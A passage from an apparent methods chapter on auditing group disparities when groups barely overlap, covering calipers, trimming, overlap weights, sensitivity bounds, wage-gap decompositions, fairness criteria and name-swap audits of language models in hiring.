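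Participants may simply have preferred a native accent, since they rewarded Martin for it just as much. The experiment can't settle this, because both effects come from the same four averages and differ only in their weights. Leaving out English also matters, because when the speech was in English, participants who perceived the candidate as Hispanic from his name and description rated him 0.14 higher (interval 0.08 to 0.20). An all-else-equal comparison that gave English speeches substantial weight could therefore also have found a preference for the Hispanic candidate.

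The experiment offers some support for the idea that people perceive race partly through other traits. When Martin spoke only English, 8% of participants thought he was Hispanic, although the description said he was White. When he spoke Spanish with a native accent, 35% did.

Researchers can also hold some traits equal and let others vary. Leavitt gives the example of police use of force. A study might hold openly carrying a weapon equal because it can justify force, but let clothing and neighborhood vary by race because they don't justify it. Health researchers similarly hold medical need equal and let income differ.

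For these mixed effects, both groups must be present at each value of the traits held equal, but not at each value of the other traits. An auditor who considers district an improper reason for refusing a loan can let it vary, and then it doesn't matter that district separates the groups. But if the auditor holds income equal, Leavitt's condition fails in the variant, because low incomes occur in only one group there.

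## Narrowing the population or adding assumptions

If the fairness question requires equal incomes, an auditor can still report an adjusted gap when the groups barely overlap. The auditor can narrow the comparison to people who have counterparts in the other group, but the gap then no longer describes most of group 1. Or the auditor can keep all of group 1 and make assumptions about the approval rates missing from the files.

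### Matching within a maximum distance

Matching narrows the population only if the analyst tells the software which pairs are too different to use. The usual way is a caliper, a maximum distance between the two members of a pair. Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006), in *Moving the Goalposts*, credit caliper matching to a 1973 paper by William Cochran and Donald Rubin. With propensity scores on the log-odds scale, person i from group 1 and person j from group 0 can form a pair only if

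|log[eᵢ / (1 − eᵢ)] − log[eⱼ / (1 − eⱼ)]| ≤ c,

where eᵢ and eⱼ are their scores and c is the caliper.

For the original lender, one-to-one matching within income bands produced 280 pairs and a gap of 6.2 points. Without a caliper, the software would also pair the 1,720 leftover low-income members of group 1 with unmatched members of group 0, 540 with middle incomes and 1,180 with high incomes. The lender approved 33.3% of group 1 and would have approved 80.2% of these partners, so the gap would be 46.9 points, most of it due to income.

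Neighboring bands are 4.5 units apart in log-odds, so any caliper smaller than 4.5 prevents matches between bands. On the probability scale, the middle and high bands are only 0.197 apart, so a caliper of 0.2 would allow matches between them. In the variant, every caliper on the log-odds scale excludes the 1,800 low-income members of group 1.

### Trimming

Trimming drops people before any matching or weighting. The analyst picks a cutoff α and keeps only people with

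α ≤ e(x) ≤ 1 − α.

Crump and colleagues looked for the cutoff that gives the most precise average. If outcomes vary equally for everyone, the variance of an average over the whole sample is proportional to the mean of

1 / [e(x)(1 − e(x))].

A person with a score of 0.5 contributes 4 to this mean, a person at 0.1 contributes 11, and a person at 0.01 contributes 101. Dropping people with extreme scores can therefore make the estimate more precise even though the sample shrinks. Crump and colleagues found that a cutoff of 0.1 is close to the best for a wide range of score distributions, and many analysts now keep only people with scores between 0.1 and 0.9 as a rule of thumb. The cutoff doesn't depend on outcomes, so an auditor can't adjust it to produce the gap they want.

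Narrowing the population can exclude most of the people in a dataset. In the job-training data also used in the OverRule paper, the best cutoff kept 312 of 2,675 people, or 12%. The variance of the resulting estimate was 40% of the variance when weighting was used to estimate an average over the trainees.

At the original lender, the 0.1 to 0.9 rule removes the low and high bands. This leaves the 180 group 1 and 720 group 0 applicants in the middle band, who make up 9% of each group. The gap between the two groups in this band is 5 points.

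The rule of thumb is a poor approximation here. A cutoff of 0.04 would drop only the high band and keep 99% of group 1. The gap would be 8.4 points with a standard error of 4.0 points, compared with a standard error of 4.1 for the middle band alone. Following the rule of thumb therefore discards 1,800 low-income members of group 1 without improving precision. An auditor can easily try each cutoff with so few bands, and software can do the same search for continuous scores.

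Trimming also works badly when one group is much smaller than the other, because propensity scores depend on the groups' relative sizes, and fixed cutoffs can exclude people who have close matches in the other group. Li and colleagues calculated variances for two normal distributions one standard deviation apart, with one group 20 times the size of the other. Weighting to the whole population gave 2.48 times the variance of an unadjusted comparison. Trimming at propensity scores of 0.1 and 0.9 before weighting raised this to 3.31 times.

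The estimate can depend heavily on the cutoff. The next table gives their estimates of how much more White adults spent on health care than Hispanic adults in 2009, after weighting to the combined population. "Truncating" means keeping everyone but replacing scores beyond the cutoff with the cutoff value.

| Range of scores | Discarding people outside it | Truncating scores outside it |
|---|---|---|
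| No limit | $699 | $699 |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | $611 | $676 |
| 0.05 to 0.95 | $1,326 | $1,028 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | $1,171 | $1,380 |

An analyst could, in good faith, report half or double the disparity by choosing a different conventional cutoff. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing racial disparities in healthcare expenditure using generalized propensity score weighting* that the choice of method could also affect statistical significance. With truncation, White participants' spending differed significantly from that of Black, Hispanic and Asian participants, but with trimming, some of these differences could fall short of significance.

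Truncation keeps everyone in the sample, but it can undo the adjustment. Suppose the auditor truncates the original lender's scores at 0.1 and 0.9, then weights group 0 to resemble group 1. Each low-income applicant in group 0 counts as 9 people instead of 22.5, and the 7,200 high-income applicants together count as 800 people instead of 20. The weighted group 0 is 42% low-income and 47% high-income, while group 1 is 90% low-income. The adjusted gap is 33.8 points instead of 9.5.

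### Overlap weights

Overlap weights avoid a cutoff by reducing each person's influence gradually. Each person's weight is the probability of belonging to the other group:

1 − e(x) for group 1, and e(x) for group 0.

In the lender's low band, each of the 1,800 members of group 1 gets a weight of 0.043 and each of the 80 members of group 0 gets 0.957, so each group's weights add up to 76.6. Each group's weights add up to 144 in the middle band and 19.9 in the high band. No weight can exceed 1, and anyone with a score of exactly 0 or 1, which means the other group has nobody like them, gets a weight of zero.

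Li and colleagues proved that, if the outcome variance is the same for everyone, no other target population gives an estimate with a smaller variance in large samples. The methods compare as follows at the original lender, with gaps and standard errors in percentage points.

| Method | Gap | Standard error | Low, middle and high incomes in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting to all of group 1 | 9.5 | 5.0 | 90%, 9%, 1% |
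| One-to-one matching with a caliper | 6.2 | 4.0 | 29%, 64%, 7% |
| Trimming at 0.1 and 0.9 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 0%, 100%, 0% |
| Trimming at 0.04 and 0.96 | 8.4 | 4.0 | 68%, 32%, 0% |
| Overlap weights | 6.3 | 3.1 | 32%, 60%, 8% |

Only overlap weights and trimming at 0.04 and 0.96 give 95% intervals that exclude zero, and both do so narrowly. If the gap were the same at every income, all five methods would estimate the same number, and overlap weights would be the obvious choice. In *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved*, a guide by some of the method's developers, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that the average over everyone and the average over the overlap population differ only if groups overlap imperfectly and effects vary between people. They advise thinking harder about which average matters when the two differ greatly.

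Many analysts use overlap weights without knowing it. Li and colleagues show that a regression with one effect for group and one for each income band gives each band the same influence as overlap weights do. This is why the regression on the variant produced a gap of 4.6 points, the same as the overlap-weighted gap.

Another advantage is that the weighted groups have identical averages on every covariate in the model if the analyst fits the propensity score by ordinary logistic regression. But some members of one group may still have no counterparts in the other. In the housing example, where all 40 salaried renters belong to group 1, the fitted model gives each of them a score of 0.50 and so a weight of 0.50, whereas the true scores would give them a weight of zero. After weighting, 39% of each group rents and 31% of each group is salaried, yet salaried renters carry 15% of the weight in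 group 1 and none in group 0.

*A primer on using balancing weights to estimate inverse probability weights* instead recommends using software to search directly for weights that balance the covariates without becoming extreme, so the analyst can keep the original target population. This can help when the weights are extreme because the propensity score is badly fitted. It cannot help at the lender, because any weights that match group 0's incomes to group 1's must put 90% of the total weight on the same 80 people.

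### Describing the people left out

Readers cannot judge a narrowed comparison unless they know who is in it. For a trimmed sample, a table of the people kept and left out is enough. The following table shows both groups for the original lender under the 0.1 to 0.9 rule.

| | Group 1, kept | Group 1, left out | Group 0, kept | Group 0, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 180 | 1,820 | 720 | 7,280 |
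| Low income | 0% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Middle income | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| High income | 0% | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Approved | 60% | 30.7% | 65% | 91.4% |

With many covariates, the auditor can describe the people left out using rules from a method such as PoRT or OverRule. Overlap weights leave out nobody outright, so a useful table compares the weighted population's characteristics with each group's unweighted characteristics. *Nicotine dependence among critically ill COVID-19 patients* does part of this. It reports the average of every covariate in the weighted population and states that the result applies to a population with those averages.

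The 5-point gap can't be extended to the 1,820 people left out of group 1. For the original lender, we know that the gap at low incomes is twice as large. In the variant, a 5-point gap in the middle band is compatible with any gap from −30 to 70 points in the low band. A narrow confidence interval around the trimmed gap doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because it measures only chance variation among the people who remain.

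When the people left out have a few counterparts, the auditor can report a separate, imprecise result for them. At the original lender, the gap at low incomes is 10 points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 21.

### A fairness measure for the overlap population

Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, use overlap weights to define a fairness measure for predictive models. They take the effect of group membership on a model's predictions, average it over the overlap population, and ignore its sign:

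U = |E{e(x)[1 − e(x)] τ(x)}| / E{e(x)[1 − e(x)]},

where τ(x) is the average effect of group membership on the prediction for people with covariates x. A value of zero counts as fair. They describe this population as having particular policy relevance because it consists of people with similar records who could easily be either White or from a minority group. Averages over everyone, in their view, often depend on people who are very unusual for their own group.

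To estimate U, they fit a neural network for the propensity score, calibrate it, and apply overlap weights. They then train models on the COMPAS records and the Adult census data to trade accuracy against U, which they calculate on the models' internal layers.

The measure has a problem unrelated to the choice of population. As Wei and Niethammer define it, the model makes its predictions from x, and the propensity score is based on the same x. Two people with the same x always get the same prediction, so τ(x) is zero everywhere and every model should score as perfectly fair. An estimate above zero can arise only because the weights fail to balance x perfectly. (Adding group membership to x would be no solution, since every propensity score would then be 0 or 1.)

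The measure could still be useful if the auditor controlled for fewer covariates than the model uses. Suppose a lender's model uses income and district, and the auditor considers income the only proper reason to refuse a loan. The auditor could then base the propensity score on income alone, and U would detect any difference in predictions that comes from district.

### Racial disparities in children's COVID-19

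*Heterogeneity in Racial and Ethnic Disparities in COVID-19 Severity Among Pediatric Inpatients* (Watson, Spaulding and Norton, 2025) uses overlap weights more straightforwardly. The study covers 8,947 patients under 19 admitted to US hospitals with COVID-19 between April 2020 and September 2022, of whom 3,858 were White, 2,936 Hispanic and 2,153 Black. To find out whether racial disparities in severe illness were larger for some children than for others, the researchers fitted separate propensity scores within each subgroup, such as children with and without complex chronic conditions. The covariates included age, insurance, medical conditions, calendar quarter and hospital type.

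| Comparison of Black and White children | Black | White | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator use, with a complex chronic condition | 14.3% | 9.8% | 4.5 points (1.2 to 7.9) |
| Ventilator use, without one | 3.2% | 3.2% | 0.0 points (−1.3 to 1.2) |
| Intensive care, government insurance | 25.9% | 20.8% | 5.1 points (2.2 to 8.1) |
| Intensive care, private insurance | 20.0% | 21.4% | −1.4 points (−6.2 to 3.5) |

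The disparity in ventilator use differed significantly between children with and without chronic conditions, and the disparity in intensive care did so between the two kinds of insurance. Watson and colleagues chose overlap weights mainly for exact balance, so that they didn't have to check averages in every subgroup. Exact balance doesn't rule out combinations of characteristics found in only one group, as the salaried renters show. The data also lacked vaccination status and detailed measures of family circumstances.

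The 14.3% ventilator rate that the abstract gives for Black inpatients with a chronic condition applies to a weighted population, though it reads like a simple count. The same White children without chronic conditions have a ventilator rate of 3.2% in the comparison with Black children and 2.7% in the comparison with Hispanic children, because each comparison has its own overlap population.

This also complicates comparisons between disparities. In the health spending data, Li and colleagues found that White adults spent $1,274 more than Asian adults and $1,264 more than Hispanic adults after overlap weighting. These nearly equal disparities describe different sets of people, so they might not be equal for any population that someone would choose in advance.

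### Does anyone need to know about the overlap population?

Overlap weights have strong support in medicine because the people they emphasize are often the ones a doctor is unsure how to treat. Matsouaka and Zhou give the example of a breastfeeding study. Some mothers cannot breastfeed for medical reasons, so the effect of breastfeeding on their infants is irrelevant to any decision, and leaving these families out improves the study. Li and colleagues likewise argue that research is most needed for patients who might get either treatment.

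This argument does not apply well to protected groups. Nobody is deciding which group a loan applicant should belong to, so an applicant with a propensity score near 0.5 is not a harder case than any other. The lender still has to decide on the 1,800 low-income applications from group 1. If those applicants are the ones complaining, a comparison on a population that is 60% middle-income will not address their complaint, since only 9% of group 1 has a middle income.

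Li and colleagues also argue that, for race, other target populations can be unrealistic. In their comparison of Asian and White adults, weighting the Asian adults to resemble the whole sample gave one Asian woman with a body mass index of 55.4 a third of her group's total statistical weight. Avoiding such a comparison is sensible. But the lender's overlap population is also unlike either group, so this argument is stronger as a case against weighting to the whole population than as a case for weighting to the overlap population.

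The overlap population sometimes resembles the group of interest. *Overlap, matching, or entropy weights* (Matsouaka, Liu and Zhou, 2022) reports a simulation in which 17% of people received a treatment. The average effect was 76.5 among the treated, 49.6 among the untreated and 69.9 in the overlap population, much closer to the effect in the smaller, treated group. When nearly all scores are low, 1 − e(x) is close to 1 for everyone in group 1, so they keep almost their full weight. Group 1 is also small at the lender, but 90% of its members have scores of 0.957 and lose most of their weight.

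Even some developers of these methods have been cautious about the populations they produce. Crump and colleagues, whose 2006 paper covers both trimming and weights proportional to e(x)(1 − e(x)), say they focus on a subpopulation because it is difficult to learn about the population they care about, not because the subpopulation is of intrinsic interest. Nethery, Mealli and Dominici (2018) warn that changing the population can make a study less useful to policymakers, whose decisions affect a different population. Susmann and colleagues object that the analyst has abandoned the original question.

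### Assumptions that narrow the range

The alternative is to keep all of group 1 in the comparison. In the variant, where m is the unknown approval rate for low-income members of group 0, the gap is 0.90m − 26.5 percentage points. Worst-case bounds allow m to be anything from 0% to 100%. An auditor who can justify a narrower range for m can tighten the bounds on the gap.

We could assume monotonicity, meaning that the approval rate never falls as income rises. Low-income members of group 0 would then be approved no more often than middle-income members, so m could not exceed 65%. The lender's approval rates rise with income in group 1 and in the part of group 0 that we can see. But the assumption could fail if a special scheme applies easier rules to low-income applications.

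Monotonicity limits m only from above. A limit on how fast approval can change with income works in both directions. In general form, this assumption, which mathematicians call Lipschitz continuity, is

|μ₀(x) − μ₀(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′),

where μ₀ is group 0's approval rate, d is the distance between two covariate profiles, and L is the largest allowed change per unit of distance. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* derives its bounds from an assumption of this kind. If one income band counts as one unit and L is 30 points, m must lie within 30 points of the middle band's 65%.

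The auditor can also take a range for m from outside the files. For example, another of the lender's branches might approve 35% to 50% of low-income applicants from group 0, depending on the year.

| Assumption in the variant | Possible values of m | Possible gaps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | −26.5 to 63.5 points |
| Approval never falls as income rises | 0% to 65% | −26.5 to 32.0 points |
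| Approval changes by at most 30 points per band | 35% to 95% | 5.0 to 59.0 points |
| Both of these | 35% to 65% | 5.0 to 32.0 points |
| Approval resembles the other branch's | 35% to 50% | 5.0 to 18.5 points |

With the last three assumptions, the auditor can conclude that group 1 is at a disadvantage, which was impossible before. With the 30-point limit, the lower end of the range has a margin of sampling error of about 4 points, so the conclusion barely holds.

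Some assumptions presuppose an answer to the question the audit is supposed to settle, which is whether the lender favors one group over the other. For example, if the auditor assumed that the lender never treats group 0 worse than group 1 at the same income, m would be at least 30% and the gap at least 0.5 points.

A smoothness limit depends on the income scale, just as the straight-line predictions did. If typical incomes are $20,000, $40,000 and $80,000, and approval can change no faster per dollar than it does between group 0's middle and high bands, the gap is between 19.8 and 44.1 points. With twenty covariates, the analyst also has to decide how many years of work experience count as the same size of difference as $10,000 of income.

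### Finding the assumption that would change the conclusion

Nobody knows the right value of L, so finding how large L can get before the conclusion fails is more informative than choosing one value. In the variant, the gap stays positive as long as m is above 29.5%, meaning that approval in group 0 falls by less than 35.5 points between the middle and low bands. Approval in group 0 falls by 27 points between the high and middle bands, and approval in group 1 falls by 30 points at each step. A fall of 35.5 points would be steeper than any of these, but not by much, and the straight line in log-odds predicted a larger fall of 42 points.

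*A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (Ma, Huang and Namkoong, 2025) turns this idea into a general method. It splits the average effect over everyone into a part from people with adequate overlap and a part from everyone else. The analyst calculates an ordinary confidence interval for the first part and, for the second, an interval that remains valid for any outcome pattern that changes no faster than L. Adding the two intervals, each at a stricter confidence level, gives an interval for the whole population. The analyst then raises L to see when the conclusion changes.

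To judge which values of L are plausible, the analyst fits an outcome model where overlap is good and measures how steeply its predictions change between pairs of people there. Ma and colleagues use a high percentile of these slopes, such as the 95th, because the largest slope may be noise. This benchmark is reasonable, but it depends on outcomes behaving similarly where the groups do not overlap.

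They also tested what happens when an analyst truncates extreme scores and picks whichever cutoff gives the shortest confidence interval. In simulated data, these intervals were too narrow to cover the true average effect reliably, and the share that contained it fell sharply as the region with poor overlap grew. Without truncation, the intervals were very wide but varied around the true effect. Truncation narrowed the intervals but left a bias that they did not reflect.

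The researchers found the same problem in data based on an experiment from the late 1980s, in which Pennsylvania offered unemployed people bonuses for finding work. Officials had assigned the offers at random, so the researchers could calculate the average effect on the logarithm of time unemployed, which was −0.2 in their sample of 539 people. They then drew samples with artificially poor overlap. As overlap worsened, the truncated analysis missed the known effect. The new method's interval for people with poor overlap contained the true value when L was set at the 80th percentile of the observed slopes.

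Ma and colleagues tested truncation under hard conditions by giving extreme propensity scores to the people with the most extreme predicted effects. Their simulations show that truncation can mislead, but not how often it does in practice. The simulations also assumed that the analyst knew the true propensity scores.

Picking the shortest interval causes part of the problem. Susmann and colleagues also let the analyst try many thresholds and report the narrowest result, but they widen all the intervals to account for the search. Their bounds describe the whole population at every threshold, so changing the threshold does not change the quantity being estimated.

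### Choosing between them

Narrowing the population works best when the auditor wants to know whether the lender treats anyone unequally. Crump and colleagues make a similar argument about drugs, where evidence of harm in one group of patients can matter even if it reveals little about the average patient. At the original lender, the overlap-weighted gap is the most precise available estimate. If it is above zero, approval rates must differ at at least one income level. A gap near zero would be much weaker evidence of equal treatment, since the lender could still treat low-income applicants unequally.

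Adding assumptions makes more sense when the complaint comes from the people without counterparts and the auditor knows something about how the lender would treat similar people in group 0. The auditor could learn this from the lender's written policy or another branch's records. Without such knowledge, a narrow range would mostly reflect the auditor's guess.

The two approaches can also be combined. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population* (Lu and Basu, 2024) presents a method for applying clinical trial results to patients unlike those in the trial. The method divides the patients into those the trial represents well, poorly or not at all. It estimates the effect for the well-represented patients in the usual way, then uses a sensitivity analysis for the rest.

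In the variant, an auditor could report a gap of 4.7 points for the 200 members of group 1 who have counterparts. For the other 1,800, the gap would be between 5 and 35 points, assuming approval never falls as income rises and changes by at most 30 points per band.

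## Fairness questions that can be answered without counterparts

In the variant of the lender example, an auditor cannot tell from the loan files how often the lender would approve low-income applicants from group 0. Some fairness questions do not depend on that rate, and the auditor may be able to answer them with repayment records, access to the lender's model or a new experiment. None of these answers substitutes for the approval gap at equal incomes.

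### Accounting for the whole gap

Economists often split a wage gap into a part that goes with differences in workers' characteristics and an unexplained part. The usual technique, the Blinder-Oaxaca decomposition, uses a regression to predict what one group would earn with the other group's characteristics, so it extrapolates wherever one group is missing. Ñopo (2008), in *Matching as a Tool to Decompose Wage Gaps*, proposed matching people instead and giving those without a match their own parts of the gap:

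raw gap = U + C + s₁(M₁ − N₁) + s₀(N₀ − M₀).

Here s₁ and s₀ are the shares of each group without counterparts. M₁ and M₀ are each group's average outcomes for people with counterparts, and N₁ and N₀ are the averages for people without them. Among people with counterparts, U is the part of the gap between the groups that remains when covariates are held equal, and C is the part that comes from different covariates.

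In the variant, the 200 members of group 1 with counterparts have an approval rate of 63%. With the same incomes, group 0's rate would be 67.7%.

| Part of the gap | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 applicants without counterparts | 90% × (63% − 30%) | 29.7 |
| Group 0 applicants without counterparts | There are none | 0 |
| Different incomes among people with counterparts | 89.5% − 67.7% | 21.8 |
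| Unexplained, among people with counterparts | 67.7% − 63% | 4.7 |
| Raw gap | 89.5% − 33.3% | 56.2 |

The auditor can therefore say, without guessing any approval rate, that more than half of the raw gap (29.7 of 56.2 points) comes from the low approval rate of applicants who have no counterparts. But the 29.7 points come from comparing members of group 1 with each other. They would be the same whether the lender would approve 23% or 38% of low-income applicants from group 0, so they could reflect low income, unequal treatment or both, and the auditor can't call them explained. The auditor also can't conclude that unequal treatment accounts for at most 4.7 points of the gap, because that figure covers only 200 people.

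The working-paper version, *Matching as a Tool to Decompose Wage Gaps* (2004), applied the method to Peru between 1986 and 2000, where 30% of working women and 23% of working men had no counterparts. Of a 45% wage gap, 11 percentage points came from these unmatched workers, 6 came from differences in characteristics among the matched workers, and 28 remained unexplained. *Detailed Gender Wage Gap Decompositions* (2024) gives the example of male professional footballers, whose pay would count toward the part of the gap due to unmatched men. That part doesn't show whether women had a fair chance of getting such jobs.

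The split also depends on what counts as a match. In *nopo*, a presentation of software for the method, Sprengholz and Hamjediers (2023) compared 6,049 native men with 2,905 immigrant women in Germany. The men earned 8.38 euros more per hour. The covariates were age, marriage, education, work experience, occupation and part-time work.

| Matching method | Men matched | Women matched | Unexplained | Different characteristics | Unmatched people |
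|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 51% | 48% | €2.41 | €5.06 | €0.92 |
| Propensity score | 100% | 97% | €2.65 | €5.65 | €0.08 |
| Propensity score, very narrow limit | 62% | 55% | €3.68 | €3.67 | €1.03 |
| Distance between covariates | 100% | 100% | €3.96 | €4.43 | €0 |

Looser matching rules give almost everyone a counterpart, but the counterparts are less alike. Sprengholz and Hamjediers warn that stricter rules may lead the analyst to attribute too much of the gap to unmatched people.

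Ñopo's method splits a difference in averages. Modenesi (2024), in *Advancing Distribution Decomposition Methods Beyond Common Supports*, extended it to whole distributions and applied it to the wealth of Black and White households in the United States. Some Black households had lifetime earnings near zero, lower than any White household's, and many White households earned more than any Black one. About 10% of households were outside the shared range of earnings. They accounted for 3% to 19% of the gap, depending on the level of wealth. Modenesi notes that ordinary reweighting gives such households a weight of zero, which effectively deletes them.

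### Common support in a large wage study

Even a very large dataset can lack counterparts for some people. Strittmatter and Wunsch (2021), in *The Gender Pay Gap Revisited with Big Data*, analyzed about 1.13 million private-sector and 405,000 public-sector employees from a 2016 survey of 1.7 million employees in Switzerland. They began with the characteristics that best predict men's wages and added others one at a time, checking at each step how many women still had a male counterpart.

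| Characteristics held equal | Private-sector women without a counterpart | Public-sector women without a counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Management position, education and age | None | 2 women |
| The ten most important | 55% | 32% |
| All that the survey recorded | 89% | 70% |

The last row probably overstates how different women and men are. The full list divides the private sector into 844,100 combinations of characteristics, with an average of 1.3 employees in each. Many women would be alone in their combination even if sex were unrelated to the characteristics.

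In the public sector, the raw gap was 13.9% among nearly all employees but only 4.5% among those with counterparts on every characteristic. Much of the public-sector gap was therefore between people the researchers could not compare. In the private sector, the raw gap hardly changed, but the unexplained gap after exact matching fell from 13.4% to 4.2%. Each added characteristic removed some women from the sample and held one more thing equal for those who remained, and both effects contributed to the fall.

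To separate the two, Strittmatter and Wunsch kept the control variables fixed and changed only the sample. Restricting it to women with counterparts on every characteristic lowered the Blinder-Oaxaca estimate by about 26%. With weighting and matching methods, the reduction ranged from 5% to 50%.

As with trimming, the smaller estimates describe only the women who remain in the sample. Strittmatter and Wunsch recommend matching exactly only on some important characteristics and using a propensity score for the rest.

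An analyst can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing the direction of the comparison, as with the variant's average over group 0. *Gender gap in the desired wages* (2025) compares the wages that male and female job applicants ask for. It reweights men to resemble women, rather than the reverse, because some subgroups contained no women.

### Error rates and calibration in each group

If a predictive model makes the decisions, an auditor can check how well it works within each group without pairing people across groups. The check requires outcome labels, which record whether the predicted event happened, such as whether a borrower repaid.

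A model satisfies equalized odds if people with the same true outcome are equally likely to get the correct prediction in both groups. It is calibrated if people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome in both groups. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) recounts a public dispute over these two criteria. The news organization ProPublica showed that COMPAS, a score for predicting re-arrest, violated equalized odds, and the score's developer, Northpointe, replied that it was calibrated. Researchers later proved that a model can't satisfy both criteria except in special cases, such as perfect prediction or equal rates of the outcome in the two groups.

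The variant can show how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose the lender replaces its loan officers with a model that uses only income. In every group, 50% of low-income applicants, 80% of middle-income applicants and 95% of high-income applicants repay. The model uses these repayment rates as its scores, and the lender approves everyone who scores at least 75%.

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
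| Applicants who would repay | 1,063 | 7,416 |
| Share of them approved | 15% | 100% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 82% | 94% |
| Repayment rate among people scoring 80% | 80% | 80% |

The model treats applicants with equal incomes identically, and its scores are correct. The 85-point difference in the second row exists because most of group 1 is below the cutoff. This difference matters greatly to the 900 low-income applicants who would have repaid, but it is not evidence that a similar person from group 0 would have got a loan.

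A calibration check can also miss a problem. The model gives all 1,800 low-income applicants a score of 50%, and half of them would repay, so the scores are calibrated. If bank statements could show which half, a lender that ignored the statements would needlessly refuse creditworthy people in group 1.

In practice, the auditor will not have all of these labels. The variant's loan officers approved 666 members of group 1, so nobody knows whether the other 1,334 would have repaid. The auditor can check calibration among borrowers, but calculating the share of creditworthy applicants whom the lender refused requires an assumption about those it turned down. The labels may also be unfair. Loftus and colleagues give the example of police who are quicker to decide that minorities have violated parole. A model could reproduce that bias and still satisfy either condition.

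### Equal risk instead of equal covariates

An auditor who wants to know whether equally creditworthy applicants have equal chances of approval could compare applicants with the same estimated risk of default instead of the same income. People with different covariates can have the same estimated risk, so this can restore some overlap, as dropping a covariate can.

Suppose 450 of the variant's low-income applicants have no debts and an 80% chance of repaying, the same as middle-income applicants in both groups. This risk level then includes 630 people from group 1 and 720 from group 0, so the probability of belonging to group 1 is 0.47. If the lender approved 40% of the 450, it would approve 45.7% of group 1 and 65% of group 0 at this risk level, a gap of 19.3 points. The other 1,350 low-income applicants would still have no counterparts if nobody in group 0 was as likely to default as they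 were.

Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, match people from different groups on a "fair-risk" score, then compare the audited model's predictions within each pair. They estimate the score from a few characteristics they consider legitimate, such as assets and credit scores. They took the idea from a controversy over the Apple Card, in which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a credit limit ten times his wife's despite similar finances. But their experiments use only one fair characteristic for each dataset. A risk score based only on income usually ranks people by income, so matching on it would not restore any overlap in the variant.

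Errors in the risk estimate can bias the comparison. If the lender records a default after one missed payment for group 1 but after three for group 0, the 450 applicants will look riskier than they are. The auditor will then compare them with less reliable people from group 0, and the gap will understate the unequal treatment. A risk score that relies on an improper characteristic such as district can also bring back included-variable bias.

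The problem is worse if the score comes from past approvals instead of repayments. Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, argue that a model trained on unfair decisions will repeat them. They propose estimating the decision each person deserved, which they treat as a hidden variable. Their method assumes that the disadvantaged group never gets better decisions than it deserves and that the advantaged group never gets worse ones. The variant's auditor cannot simply assume this, since whether the lender favors group 1 is still an open question there.

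### Querying the model

When a model makes the decisions, the auditor can often run it on applicants who don't exist. If f(x, z) is the model's output for covariates x and group z, the auditor calculates

f(x, 0) − f(x, 1)

for each of the 1,800 low-income files in the variant, changing only the group. If the lender's model were one of the two lines fitted earlier to group 0's approval rates, these queries would show which.

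Querying the model shows how it treats a low-income applicant from group 0, but not whether that treatment is right. No such applicant has ever borrowed from the lender, so the auditor has no repayments to check the model's output against. The method also cannot recover past human decisions. An analyst could train a second model to imitate the loan officers and query that instead, but it would also be extrapolating for low-income applicants from group 0.

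If the model has no input for group, then by definition changing only a person's group does not change the model's output. The model may still use a proxy such as district, and the auditor then has to decide which inputs to change together.

### Changing the name on a résumé

Language models take text as input, so an auditor can change a signal of group membership, usually a name, and leave the rest of the document alone. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models this way. It used 6,006 entry-level US job postings and created four pairs of candidates for each, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. The candidates in each pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model saw one candidate at a time and answered yes or no to offering a phone interview.

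GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, returned yes 2.12 percentage points more often for White-sounding names than for Black-sounding names (95% interval 1.82 to 2.43). None of the thirteen later models significantly favored White-sounding names. Nine favored Black-sounding names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, although two of those results would not remain significant after correcting for testing fourteen models. The other four showed no clear difference. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, but the older generation consists of a single model.

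The average gap can also hide how often the name matters. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest gap in favor of Black-sounding names, gave different answers to the two candidates in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. The size of the gap implies that about 2,180 of these decisions favored the Black-sounding name and 1,460 the White-sounding one. Some of the differences may be random variation in the model's output, but an applicant who loses an interview because of a name is harmed even if the average gap is near zero.

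Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested newer models on hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, using twelve basic profiles in each field and forty names that signaled race and gender. The models rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applicants in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between White applicants and other groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, but not in lending or triage, the results ruled out a ranking penalty as large as the one an earlier study had reported.

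They also found several ways for an audit to go wrong:

- When four candidates were identical except for their names, the models always ranked them equally. They also did so when only a hobby or neighborhood differed, so a tie revealed nothing about race.
- Asked afterward what such a request was for, the models usually described it as a fairness or bias test. An obvious audit may therefore not show how they treat ordinary applications.
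- Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places in the ranking, at least as much as any demographic difference on that measure.
- In a test of different instructions, Black-sounding names at first appeared to lose 0.32 points. But they had ended up on weaker applications, and the difference shrank to 0.01 once the researchers compared names on the same applications.

Even a well-designed name swap measures only the effect of changing the name while the rest of the document stays the same. Vohra and Ravikiran note that names also suggest social class. Other parts of a document can reveal a person's group too. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites evidence that language models make racially biased decisions from dialect alone, and that the prose of résumés reveals people's demographic identity even after identifying details are removed. A model could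 therefore ignore names and still disadvantage people for the way they write.

### Counterparts by relative position

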